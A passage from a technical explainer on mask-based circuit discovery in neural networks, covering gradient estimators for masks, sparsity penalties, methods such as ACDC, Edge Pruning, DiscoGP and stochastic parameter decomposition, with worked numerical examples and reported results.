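where 1(s > 0.5) is the rounded value, and the gradient calculation treats everything in the brackets as a constant. If s is 0.7, the brackets contain 0.3 and the mask is 1, but its gradient is the gradient of s.

With this trick the network always runs with components fully on or fully off, so no component can be kept at a mask value of 0.3, but the gradient is biased. Suppose the error in the output is (1 − m)², where m is the mask value, so that removing the component raises the error by 1. When m is 1, the slope of the error is 0, and the component seems not to matter. When m is 0, the slope is −2, twice the true effect. If the component is on 90% of the time, the average slope is −0.2, a fifth of the true effect.

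### Step functions with a substitute gradient

Gao and colleagues leave out the noise. Each node in their sparse models has a score, and its mask is 1 if the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. This is the step function that gradient descent can't handle, so they use the slope of a sigmoid when computing the gradient. That slope is 0.25 at a score of zero and about 0.045 at a score of 3 or −3, so the scores closest to the threshold are the easiest to change.

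Without noise, the search doesn't test the effect of switching a component off until that component's score crosses zero. This causes a problem if the search minimises the divergence between the masked network's output and the original's. When every mask is 1, the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and all its slopes are zero. At first only the penalty has any effect, and it lowers every score until some components switch off and the output changes. Gao and colleagues minimised the task loss instead, which needn't start at its minimum. They report that their search often left in nodes that had almost no effect, and they removed some of these by hand. The size of a circuit found this way is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest one.

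### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson's method, uniform gradient sampling, estimates the effect of removing a component completely. Each connection has a trainable probability θ of belonging to the circuit. For each input, the method draws its mask as follows, with w = θ(1 − θ):

- a uniform random value between 0 and 1, with probability w
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

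At θ = 0.5, these probabilities are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. At θ = 0.9, they are 9%, 85.5% and 5.5%. Partial masks thus become rarer as it becomes clearer whether a connection belongs in the circuit.

To update θ, the method averages the slope of the divergence over the draws in which that connection's mask was partial, and adds the slope of the penalty. This works because, if all other masks stay fixed, the average slope between 0 and 1 equals the divergence with the connection fully kept minus the divergence with it fully ablated. For the error (1 − m)², the slope is −2(1 − m), which averages to −1 over all values of m. This is the true effect that the straight-through estimator missed.

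Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. Greater-Than uses prompts like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a later year. With all four replacement methods, uniform gradient sampling found circuits with a lower divergence at any given size than every other method tested, including hard concrete masks on the same connections.

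On IOI with counterfactual replacement, it found a circuit of 385 connections with a divergence of 0.220. An earlier method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time and ablates each one whose removal raises the divergence by less than a set amount. Its smallest circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many connections, and its best circuit of a similar size had nearly twice the divergence. These are large gains, but they come from one small model and two simple tasks.

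Gradient-based masks are also practical for optimal ablation. The best replacement constants depend on which connections are ablated, so ACDC would have to train new constants for every circuit it tested. With hard concrete masks or uniform gradient sampling, gradient descent can train the constants and the mask together.

### Leaky hard sigmoids

Bushnaq and colleagues use a second network rather than training a separate mask parameter for each input. This network reads the model's activations and outputs a number z for every subcomponent at every position in the text. A hard sigmoid clamps z to the range from 0 to 1. The result, called the subcomponent's causal importance, measures how much of it must be kept.

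A hard sigmoid is flat below 0 and above 1. If z falls to −2, the causal importance is 0 and small changes in z do nothing, so the subcomponent can stay off permanently even when the output needs it. At z = 3, the penalty can't pull the subcomponent back down, for the same reason. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use two "leaky" versions of the function, each of which lets a little gradient through on one side:

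- **The lower-leaky version** sets the masks for the runs that compare outputs. Its value is still exactly 0 when z is below 0, but the gradient calculation lets through 1% of any gradient that would raise z. It blocks gradients that would lower z, which would otherwise make z more and more negative.
- **The upper-leaky version** goes into the penalty. Above 1 it keeps rising with a slope of 0.01, so the penalty still pulls weakly on a subcomponent whose z is too high.

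In an earlier version of their method, published in 2025, the lower-leaky function itself sloped downwards below 0, so z = −5 gave a mask of −0.05. This was a flaw because a negative mask subtracts part of a subcomponent from the weight matrix, which isn't ablation. One such mask does little, but a hundred masks of −0.05 can change a matrix by as much as five whole subcomponents. If the penalty counts negative masks as zeros, as the current upper-leaky function would, it doesn't penalize these changes either.

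Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. The earlier work had also reported that an overly strong penalty split subcomponents into several spurious pieces. This splitting "largely disappears" when the masks can't fall below zero, so it came mostly from a fault in the mask function rather than from the pressure to use too few components.

### What the penalty does to a half-kept component

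All these methods also need a penalty on the mask. The penalty from the first section, λ Σ mᵢ, is known as L1. It pushes every mask toward 0 with the same force, including masks on components that the output needs. Suppose we measure the error of the four-unit network by its squared difference from 3 and set λ to 0.9. The sum of error and penalty is then lowest when only unit 1 is kept, with a mask of 0.95 instead of 1, because raising the mask to 1 would add more to the penalty than it would reduce the error.

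An Lp penalty uses mᵖ in place of each mask value m. It is the same as L1 at p = 1 and approaches L0 as p approaches 0. The table shows the value of each penalty for a mask of 0.5, and how strongly each penalty pushes masks of different sizes towards zero, all in multiples of λ.

| Penalty | Cost at 0.5 | Pull at 0.05 | Pull at 0.5 | Pull at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
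| p = 1 (L1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| p = 0.4 | 0.76 | 2.41 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| exact L0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 2, the penalty's pull toward 0 weakens as the mask shrinks, so a mask that starts at 0.5 tends to end up small but not zero. With L1, the pull is constant. At p = 0.4, the pull grows as the mask shrinks, so a mask that drops below 0.5 is likely to continue to 0 unless removing the component would clearly change the output. Exact L0 penalizes a mask of 0.5 as much as a mask of 1, but doesn't push it in either direction.

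The expected L0 of a hard concrete mask has a slope with respect to log α. The penalty depends on log α rather than on the sampled mask, so it is the same whether the sample is 0.5 or 1. At log α = 0, where the typical mask is 0.5, the penalty is 0.83λ and its slope is 0.14λ. The slope is steepest when the mask is nonzero half the time, and it falls to about 0.01λ at log α = 3. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on components that are almost certain to be kept, which avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes.

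The choice of p also affects whether the search tends to keep one whole component or several partial ones. In the four-unit network, the mask (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) gives an output of exactly 3 (1.8 + 1.2). Its penalty is 0.72λ at p = 2, 1.2λ at p = 1 and 1.63λ at p = 0.4. Keeping unit 1 alone has a penalty of λ at any p, so of these three values, only p = 2 gives the partial mask the lower penalty.

Although this favors a low p, training with one throughout is hard. At p = 0.4, the pull toward zero grows as a mask shrinks, so a component whose mask falls early by accident may never recover. Bushnaq and colleagues note that training is much easier at around p = 2, so they start there and lower p steadily to 0.4 over 400,000 training steps. On that schedule, keeping unit 1 alone would start to incur a smaller penalty than the blend at about step 160,000, when p falls below 1.36. L0 tends to start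 high and fall throughout training, so its early value is a poor guide to its final one. Bushnaq and colleagues also had to tune λ carefully, because too high a value made the decomposition collapse and reproduce the outputs badly, while too low a value left too many subcomponents active.

Instead of choosing λ by hand, Bhaskar and colleagues set a target t for the share of connections to remove. If the current share is s, their penalty is

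λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

During training, they adjust λ₁ and λ₂ by gradient ascent, which raises the penalty while the share of connections removed is below the target, t. They also raise t gradually from 0. Training usually ends slightly below the target, so they recommend a final t above 1, even though no more than 100% of the connections can be removed.

### Rounding the mask

A circuit is a definite set of components, so we have to turn a soft mask into a hard one before we can report a circuit. This can change the output a great deal. The mask (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) gives exactly 3, but rounding both 0.6s up to 1 gives 5. Rounding can also remove an error, as it does when the shrunken mask on unit 1 goes from 0.95 to 1. The divergence during training therefore isn't a reliable guide to the final circuit's divergence, which we have to measure again after rounding.

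For hard concrete masks, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise, then compute sigmoid(log α), stretch it and clamp it. The final mask is exactly 0 if log α is below −2.40 and exactly 1 if it is above 2.40. A component with log α at −2.40 still had a nonzero mask in 31% of the training draws, so this step can remove components that the network had been using fairly often. Components with log α between the two limits get fractional masks, which are fine for compression but not for identifying a circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues convert their masks to 0 or 1 with a threshold such as 0.5.

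Straight-through masks are already hard during training, but they are sampled at random, so the final combination may have rarely come up. If a circuit has twenty components and each was independently on in 90% of draws, all twenty were on together in only about 12%.

The threshold can matter a lot. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues turned their language model's causal importances into masks in four ways and measured the loss on ordinary text. The full model's loss is 2.71.

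| Mask | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 if causal importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 |
| 1 if causal importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 |
| the causal importance itself | 2.99 |
| 1 if causal importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 |

The differences between the thresholds are small compared with the gap to the full model. Their order makes sense because the decomposition was trained with masks anywhere between a subcomponent's causal importance and 1. Rounding a causal importance of 0.3 up to 1 stays within that range, but a threshold of 0.5 rounds it down to 0, which is outside the range.

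A fixed threshold doesn't let the user choose the circuit's size or error. To reach a particular error, such as the task loss of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues usually aim for, the user can instead rank the components by their trained scores and keep the top k, using the smallest k that reaches the target. Bisection finds this k quickly, in about twenty tests for a million components. If keeping half the components works, the next test keeps a quarter, and if it fails, the next test keeps three quarters, and so on.

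Bisection is reliable only if adding components never makes the output worse, which is not always the case. Suppose the four units are ranked. Keeping the top two gives an output of 5, so the search moves up to three, which gives 3. It returns a circuit of three units, although the first unit alone would have been enough.

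## How few components are enough for one task?

Most circuit searches train a single mask on prompts that all require the same skill, so every prompt runs through the same kept components. In one 13-billion-parameter model, about a thousand of the 3.9 million connections did nearly as well as the whole model on a logic task. But a thousand connections can still involve a large share of the weights, so the size of the kept set depends heavily on whether we count connections or weights.

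### Subnetwork probing and ACDC

Researchers often test whether a model has learned something, such as parts of speech, by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations. However, the probe may learn the task by itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead left the weights of BERT, an older language model, unchanged. For each task, they trained a hard concrete mask to remove the weights or neurons that the task didn't need, along with only a simple output layer.

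The kept subnetworks tagged parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a conventional probe. On the harder task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, the subnetworks scored 86.9% and the probe scored 76.7%. A much cruder mask, with just 72 entries that each switched a whole matrix on or off, also worked well on both tasks.

They then repeated the search on a copy of BERT with random weights. The sentence-structure score fell to 39.8%, but the part-of-speech score fell only to 71.5%. A mask and an output layer can evidently learn a fair amount even when the network is untrained.

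In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the method researchers had been using to find circuits by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, is the one-at-a-time search mentioned earlier. It works back from the output towards the input, replacing the value each connection carries with the value it carries on an altered prompt.

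On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier work by hand had already identified all 68.

ACDC's threshold limits how much each removal may raise the divergence but not the total, so thousands of small rises can add up. The result can depend on the order in which ACDC tests connections, as Conmy and colleagues found in one of their experiments. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. ACDC is also slow because it runs the model again for every connection.

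### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues train masks on all the connections at once, with a method called Edge Pruning. An ordinary transformer makes this awkward, because once the model has added two outputs together in the residual stream, there is no way to remove one of them for a single later component. Edge Pruning therefore stores every component's output separately and lets each later component add up its own selection. Component i receives

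Σⱼ [mⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − mⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j on the original prompt, ỹⱼ is its output on an altered prompt, and mⱼᵢ is the mask on the connection from j to i. With every mask at 1, this is the ordinary residual stream. Storing all the outputs takes a lot more memory.

Each component also has a mask, and a connection stays only if both its own mask and the mask of the component it comes from are on. Bhaskar and colleagues added the component masks because very small circuits were hard to reach without them. A useless component can have many outgoing connections, and turning off its mask removes them all at once. The search minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus the penalty described earlier, which pushes the share of removed connections towards a target.

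The circuits were tested on examples that the search hadn't used, unlike in earlier studies. On IOI prompts with 30 different sentence patterns, a circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's connections was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. On prompts with only one pattern, the two methods were about equal except on the smallest circuits, so the advantage seems to come from handling varied prompts.

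Another method, attribution, uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection and keeps the connections with the largest estimates. With 3.4% of the connections kept and 200 training examples, the divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution. Attribution took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC over five hours.

The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, where finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. The model had to evaluate expressions like "(True and False) or (not False)". Bhaskar and colleagues prompted it with either an instruction or three worked examples, and searched for a circuit for each kind of prompt.

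| Kept set | Connections | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the connections and loses at most 2.75 points of accuracy on its own kind of prompt. A circuit with similar accuracy can still give different answers from the full model. The instruction circuit agreed with the full model on only 90% of prompts. If both always answer "True" or "False", the circuit was wrong and the model right on about 6.4% of prompts, while the circuit was right and the model wrong on about 3.6%.

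Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one connection on average, so chance can't explain an overlap of 653. But those 653 are only 35% of the connections that appear in either circuit, and they perform clearly worse on their own. Some of the difference may come from the search rather than from the prompts. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 small for the same task with different random starts, pairs of circuits typically overlapped by only 50–70% on the same measure.

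A circuit of a thousand connections is still hard to understand. The researchers managed to interpret only a small region of it, in which one head attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and a later head reads the result. The connections are between whole heads and MLP blocks, so every MLP block in the circuit still has all its neurons and weights.

### DiscoGP: masks on weights and connections

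Yu and colleagues mask individual weights as well as connections, and replace whatever they ablate with zero. Their method, DiscoGP, minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_faithful + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse.

L_faithful is small when the kept set gives a high probability to the full model's answer. L_sparse is the average probability that a weight's mask is on, plus the same average for connections. For L_complete, the search swaps the mask's 1s and 0s so that only the rest of the network runs. This term is smallest when the rest of the network gives every possible answer the same probability.

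The completeness term is meant for networks that can do a task by two separate routes. Without it, the smallest kept set would contain only one route, and the remainder would still do the task by the other. Requiring the remainder to fail favors keeping both. But if both routes depend on the same early component, keeping one route, including that component, is enough to make the remainder fail, so the search can still leave out the rest of the other route.

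The table gives results for IOI on GPT-2 small, where guessing between the two names gives 50%.

| Search | Weights kept | Connections kept | Accuracy of kept set | Accuracy of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight masks only | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| DiscoGP, connections only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |

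Weight masks alone removed 98% of the weights but no connections, and 93.6% of the components stayed active. With both kinds of mask, only 17.3% of the components stayed active. The result also depends on the task. When the same method searched for circuits that recall facts, it kept 3.25% of the weights but 80.8% of the components, so the remaining weights were spread across most of the network.

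ACDC's circuit did no better than guessing, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that it isn't faithful. In a sense the test is unfair, because ACDC chose its connections using values from altered prompts and was then tested without them. Yu and colleagues reply that those values give the circuit far too much help. On IOI, the activations from the original and altered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. But the two prompts differ only in their names, so their activations should be similar, and the small difference may carry the information about the names. The result does show that ACDC's circuit needs the rest of the network to supply a normal background. DiscoGP's IOI circuit had to supply that background itself, and it kept all the MLP blocks and more of the early heads than ACDC's did.

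*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ranks the methods similarly. It notes that searches that train all their masks together tend to outperform greedy ones, and that DiscoGP has the best reported results.

### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

In all these circuits, the components that remain are hard to interpret because each one connects to many others. Gao and colleagues changed the model rather than the search method. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 tasks. Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote.

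Their masks sit on nodes, which are much smaller than heads. A node is one of four things:

- a single neuron
- a single channel of an attention head (one entry in its query, key or value)
- a place where a block reads one number from the residual stream
- a place where a block writes one number to the residual stream

An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one number from the residual stream and writes one back makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

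Each node has one mask entry, which applies to every token of every prompt in the task. An ablated node is fixed at its average value over all the training text. Gao and colleagues prefer this average to the node's value on an altered prompt because it makes the circuit more complete. For example, one task is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Replacing a node's value with its value from the other prompt would leave the name intact, so the search could drop the part of the model that copies it. In early experiments, circuits found this way scored well but were unsatisfying to read.

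The search uses the step-function masks described earlier and minimises

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept).

The constant c works like λ and usually starts at 0.0001. After training, the bisection described earlier finds the number of nodes that gives the target task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. This node count can be very different from the number kept during training. The pruned models are often over- or underconfident, so the method rescales and shifts their final logits. Gao and colleagues say they don't know whether this is principled in general.

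They also tuned the search's settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs for each combination. Early runs were generally poor, and later ones were much better. A single search with default settings may therefore produce a circuit much larger than necessary.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Part of this gap comes from measuring size mainly by counting edges. In a dense model, a kept neuron has an edge to every channel that the circuit lets it read, whereas in a sparse model most of those weights are zero. Counting edges is still reasonable, because someone trying to understand the circuit has to follow them.

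The trained masks also found much smaller circuits than attribution at every target loss. Attribution estimates each node's effect separately, so it has the same weakness as testing components one at a time. Hard concrete masks didn't beat the step-function masks either.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

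### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow from beginning to end. An example prompt for this task contains a string that opens with a double quote.

1. The opening token enters the residual stream as a list of numbers.
2. A neuron in the first MLP block detects quotes. It is positive for both single and double opening quotes.
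3. A second neuron in the same block classifies them. It is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
4. In layer 10, one attention head uses the detector as its key, which determines how much attention a token gets, and the classifier as its value, which is what the head copies.
5. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening quote, and copies the classifier's value from there.
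6. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing quote, and a negative value raises the logit of the single one.

The two neurons, the head's query-key channel, and its value channel perform the main computation. Most of the other nodes are places where these components read from or write to the residual stream.

The head finds the right token because the opening quote's attention score, the query times the key, is much higher than the other tokens' scores. In a made-up example, the query is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening quote and 0 at the other 19 tokens, so the scores are 6 and 0. The opening quote then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or 95.5%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs about +0.955 when the opening quote is double and −0.955 when it is single.

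This circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges between the four main parts and the rest of the model. Some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't, so the circuit explains only what they do when the model closes strings.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Some channels detect opening brackets, an attention head averages the detections over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues simplified this circuit by hand and rescaled two activations to make up for parts they had removed.

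This account predicts that the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model does make this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. They could also make the full model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment beforehand. These results are better evidence than a low task loss, because they show how the original model behaves on prompts that the search never used.

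### Speech models and edited facts

Wei and colleagues applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that process recorded speech. Across six kinds of classification, the circuits kept between 0.6% and 7.6% of the weights and between 0.3% and 7% of the connections.

Many of the circuits did better than the full models. At recognising which of 15 vowels a speaker had pronounced, Wav2Vec 2.0 with a trained output layer scored 55.3% and its circuit scored 85.6%, so the mask had changed the model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues also trained masks on a version of the network with random, untrained weights and a random, untrained output layer, and it scored 74.3%. They conclude that the masks must be using something the trained models had learned, because circuits in those models did better. That seems right, but the masked random network also beat the full trained one, so a small, accurate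 circuit is weak evidence that the model was already doing the task that way.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested how well a single mask transfers. They used ROME and MEMIT, two methods that change a fact in a language model by altering the weights of one or a few MLP blocks. An edit might, for example, change the discoverer of krypton to Marie Curie. Holmov and colleagues trained one mask on thousands of such edits to make the edited models rank the original facts above the edited ones again. Here the goal was to remove as few weights as possible, and the mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited layer's weights, depending on the model and the editing method.

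The masks restored the original preference for 68–82% of edits they hadn't been trained on. When a mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Different edits therefore seem to depend on many of the same weights, and the old facts are still somewhere in the model. But the new edits came from the same ten types of fact as the training edits, so these results don't show that a mask would transfer to other types.

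### What an average over prompts hides

A search for one mask per task minimises an average over prompts, which can hide large failures on a few of them. Suppose λ is 0.05, so the search removes a component if doing so raises the average divergence by less than 0.05. If removing a component raises the divergence by 1 on 2% of the prompts and has no effect on the others, the average rises by only 0.02. The search therefore removes the component, even though the model's output on those 2% of prompts depends heavily on it.

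The same is true of a target for the task loss. A circuit could reach an average loss of 0.15 by having a loss of 0.15 on every prompt, or by having a loss of 0.05 on 95% of the prompts and 2.05 on the rest. The average is the same, but the second circuit gives the right answer a probability of only 13% on one prompt in twenty.

Averaging over prompts can also make circuits too large. If removing a component raises the divergence by 1 on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, the average rise is 0.5, and the mask keeps the component for every prompt. If a task has 20 kinds of prompt, and each needs the same 10 components plus 5 of its own, the mask for the task has to keep 110 components, though no prompt uses more than 15. Someone reading the circuit might look for a single mechanism that combines all 110.

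Similarly, the quote detector matters only at the opening quote, but Gao and colleagues' mask keeps it at every token position in the prompt.

How many components are enough for a task therefore depends on how varied its prompts are. The 9-edge circuit comes from prompts that differ mainly in one token, and a broader task, such as closing any kind of bracket or quote, would need more edges. Researchers can catch the rare failures by checking the divergence on each prompt, or by requiring it to stay below the limit on every prompt, as De Cao and colleagues did. But neither check shows which of the kept components a given prompt needs.

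## How is a separate mask found for each input?

A mask for a whole task has to keep every component that any of the prompts needs, but many of those components do nothing on most prompts. For example, many networks have ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. If a neuron's total is −4, it already outputs 0, so ablating it to zero changes nothing. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that part of a weight matrix has no effect when it reads from a direction at right angles to the current activations.

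*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact matter on inputs that call for it, but removing them on other inputs should not change the output.

Most circuit searches can't detect when different inputs use different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that they average each connection's score over a dataset, which assumes, without testing it, that every example uses the same mechanism. Finding a separate mask for each input avoids this assumption.

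However, different masks don't always mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying tokens, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but a core shared by most token-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. So if two inputs get different masks, it's worth checking whether each mask also works on the other input.

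A researcher can get a mask for each input either by running a new search for every prompt or by training a second network to predict the mask.

### A new search for every prompt

The gradient methods described earlier also work on a dataset of one prompt. De Cao and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies sentences as positive or negative, with a mask over the words. They used sentences of up to 25 words, short enough to find the smallest sufficient set of words by exact search. Hard concrete masks, fitted to each sentence separately, found an optimal set for 33% of the sentences. REINFORCE, a noisier method that tries random masks and makes the better ones more likely, found one for 9%.

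Searching a whole language model is harder. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. It reports that methods built for whole tasks often fail to find a circuit that is both small and faithful, and it gets better results by sampling several candidate circuits and choosing the best.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a method that takes less compute. It scores the components by attribution on each prompt and keeps the top few percent as that prompt's circuit. It then builds a circuit for the task from the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the per-prompt circuits. In the earlier example, a task has 20 kinds of prompt, and each kind needs the same 10 components plus 5 of its own. If the per-prompt circuits are right, setting the share to 100% gives the 10 common components, and the per-prompt circuits show the other 5 for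 each kind.

### Hindsight bias

De Cao and colleagues argue that a mask fitted to one input can remove parts of it that the network uses and still preserve the output. They trained a small network to read a series of digits and decide, for instance, whether it contained more 8s than 1s. For the digits 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, the answer is yes. It is still yes if we erase all but one 8, so an exact search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer returns a single 8. But the network must have counted both 8s and 1s, because it was right more than 99% of the time.

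They call this problem hindsight bias. Erasing the other digits is safe only because we already know that the 8s win, which the network could not determine before counting.

The same thing happened with a BERT model trained to answer questions about a passage. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The exact search kept the answer and erased nearly everything else, including the question. The model picks the answer when it is almost the only text left, but this doesn't show that the model didn't use the question when it had the full text.

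Differentiable masking, or DiffMask, trains a second network to predict which tokens can be removed without changing the model's output much. This network has a small classifier for each layer, which takes the model's internal states up to that layer as input and predicts whether to keep each token. A token is kept only if every classifier so far has predicted that it should be. A trained vector replaces the erased tokens, and the model runs again on the masked input. Training minimises the number of tokens kept across the whole dataset while limiting how much the output may change.

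This makes it much harder to exploit a single input, because the same small classifiers have to work for every input and can use only what the model has computed so far. In the digit task, the classifier at the input layer kept all the digits, since nothing there shows which ones the question is about. One layer later, where the model has combined the digits with the question, the classifier dropped everything except the 8s and 1s. For the question about the Broncos, DiffMask kept the question and the possible answers. BERT took 13 to 16 of its 24 layers to rule out the "Santa Clara Marriott", a hotel also mentioned in the passage.

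De Cao and colleagues note that an earlier method also trained a second network to predict masks, but let it read later layers, which brings back the hindsight bias. They also found that fitting DiffMask to the Broncos example alone gave a result much like that of the exact search.

The restriction also makes the kept sets larger than the smallest possible ones, because a classifier has to keep a token until the model's states show that the token is irrelevant, even if it has no effect in the end. That seems acceptable if the aim is to find out what the model relied on.

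### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

DiffMask covers tokens and internal states, not weights. Braun and colleagues wanted to find which part of a network's weights each input uses, without assuming in advance that the parts are neurons, heads or layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), learns the parts and decides which of them to use on each input. Each part is a full set of weights for the whole network, and training has three aims:

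- The parts should add up to the original weights.
- A few of them should be enough to reproduce the output on any input.
- Each part should be simple, which means that its matrices should have low rank and it should involve few layers.

For each input, APD computes the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights and uses it to estimate each part's contribution, or attribution. It then adds up the k parts with the largest attributions, runs the network with only those weights, and trains them to give the original output.

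APD worked on small artificial networks, but k was hard to set. It should equal the number of parts that an input uses, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. If an input uses three mechanisms and k is 2, for example, training favors merging two of them into one part. If k is 5, training can spread the three mechanisms over five parts. Braun and colleagues instead fixed the total for a batch of inputs, which lets the number vary between inputs, but the total is still a guess. They found that some parts then did only a portion of a computation, while other parts did the rest.

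The attributions were also unreliable, because a gradient gives the effect of a tiny change rather than the effect of removing a whole part. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, so that the first gets 99.995% of the attention, and one part supplies the whole score of 10. The slope here is so small that the gradient predicts a loss of only 0.05 percentage points if we remove the part, but the attention actually falls to 50%. Such errors can reinforce themselves, because APD trains the parts it selects, even if they are the wrong ones.

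Finally, APD is expensive, since every part takes up as much memory as the original network.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both k and the attributions. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

The vector V_c determines what subcomponent c reads from the incoming activations, and U_c determines what it writes. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, storing a subcomponent as these two vectors takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so SPD can separate more mechanisms than the matrix has dimensions.

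SPD then predicts a causal importance, g, for each subcomponent on each input. Each subcomponent has its own very small network, which makes this prediction from a single number, V_c · a, where a is the list of activations entering the matrix. The prediction therefore depends only on how strongly the subcomponent responds. A hard sigmoid (in practice a leaky one) keeps g between 0 and 1.

The causal importance is the lowest value that the mask may take. SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and sets the mask to

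m = g + (1 − g) r,

so m is uniformly distributed between g and 1. At g = 1 the mask is always 1, and at g = 0 it can be anything from 0 to 1. A causal importance of 0.95 means that the network can do without up to 5% of the subcomponent, but it can also use all of it.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and record its outputs and the activations entering each matrix.
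2. Predict g for every subcomponent on every input.
3. Draw the random masks and build a new version of each matrix, Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ.
4. Run the network with all the new matrices at once and compare its output with the original.
5. Run it again with only one layer's matrix replaced, and repeat this for each layer.
6. Update the subcomponents and the small networks by gradient descent.

The total to minimise is

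L = L_faithful + β₁ L_all + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ gᵖ.

L_faithful is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. L_all is the divergence from step 4, and L_layer is the average divergence from step 5. The last term is an Lp penalty on causal importance, like those discussed earlier.

L_all is noisy because every subcomponent has a random mask at once. L_layer is less noisy because it changes only one matrix at a time, though it still measures divergence at the network's final output. Using L_layer shouldn't change which solution is best, because replacing one layer is the same as drawing r = 1 everywhere else.

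SPD needs the penalty because it could otherwise reach a perfect score by predicting g = 1 for everything, which would leave the network intact and explain nothing. The penalty lowers g until the random masks start to damage the output.

### An example with three subcomponents

Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix W has these three subcomponents, written row by row:

- A is (1, 1), (2, 2), which is the outer product of (1, 2) and (1, 1).
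- B is (5, 0), (0, 0), the outer product of (1, 0) and (5, 0).
- C is (0, 0), (0, 10), the outer product of (0, 1) and (0, 10).

Their sum is W = (6, 1), (2, 12). Suppose also that the rest of the network only checks whether the first output is at least 2 and copies the second output exactly.

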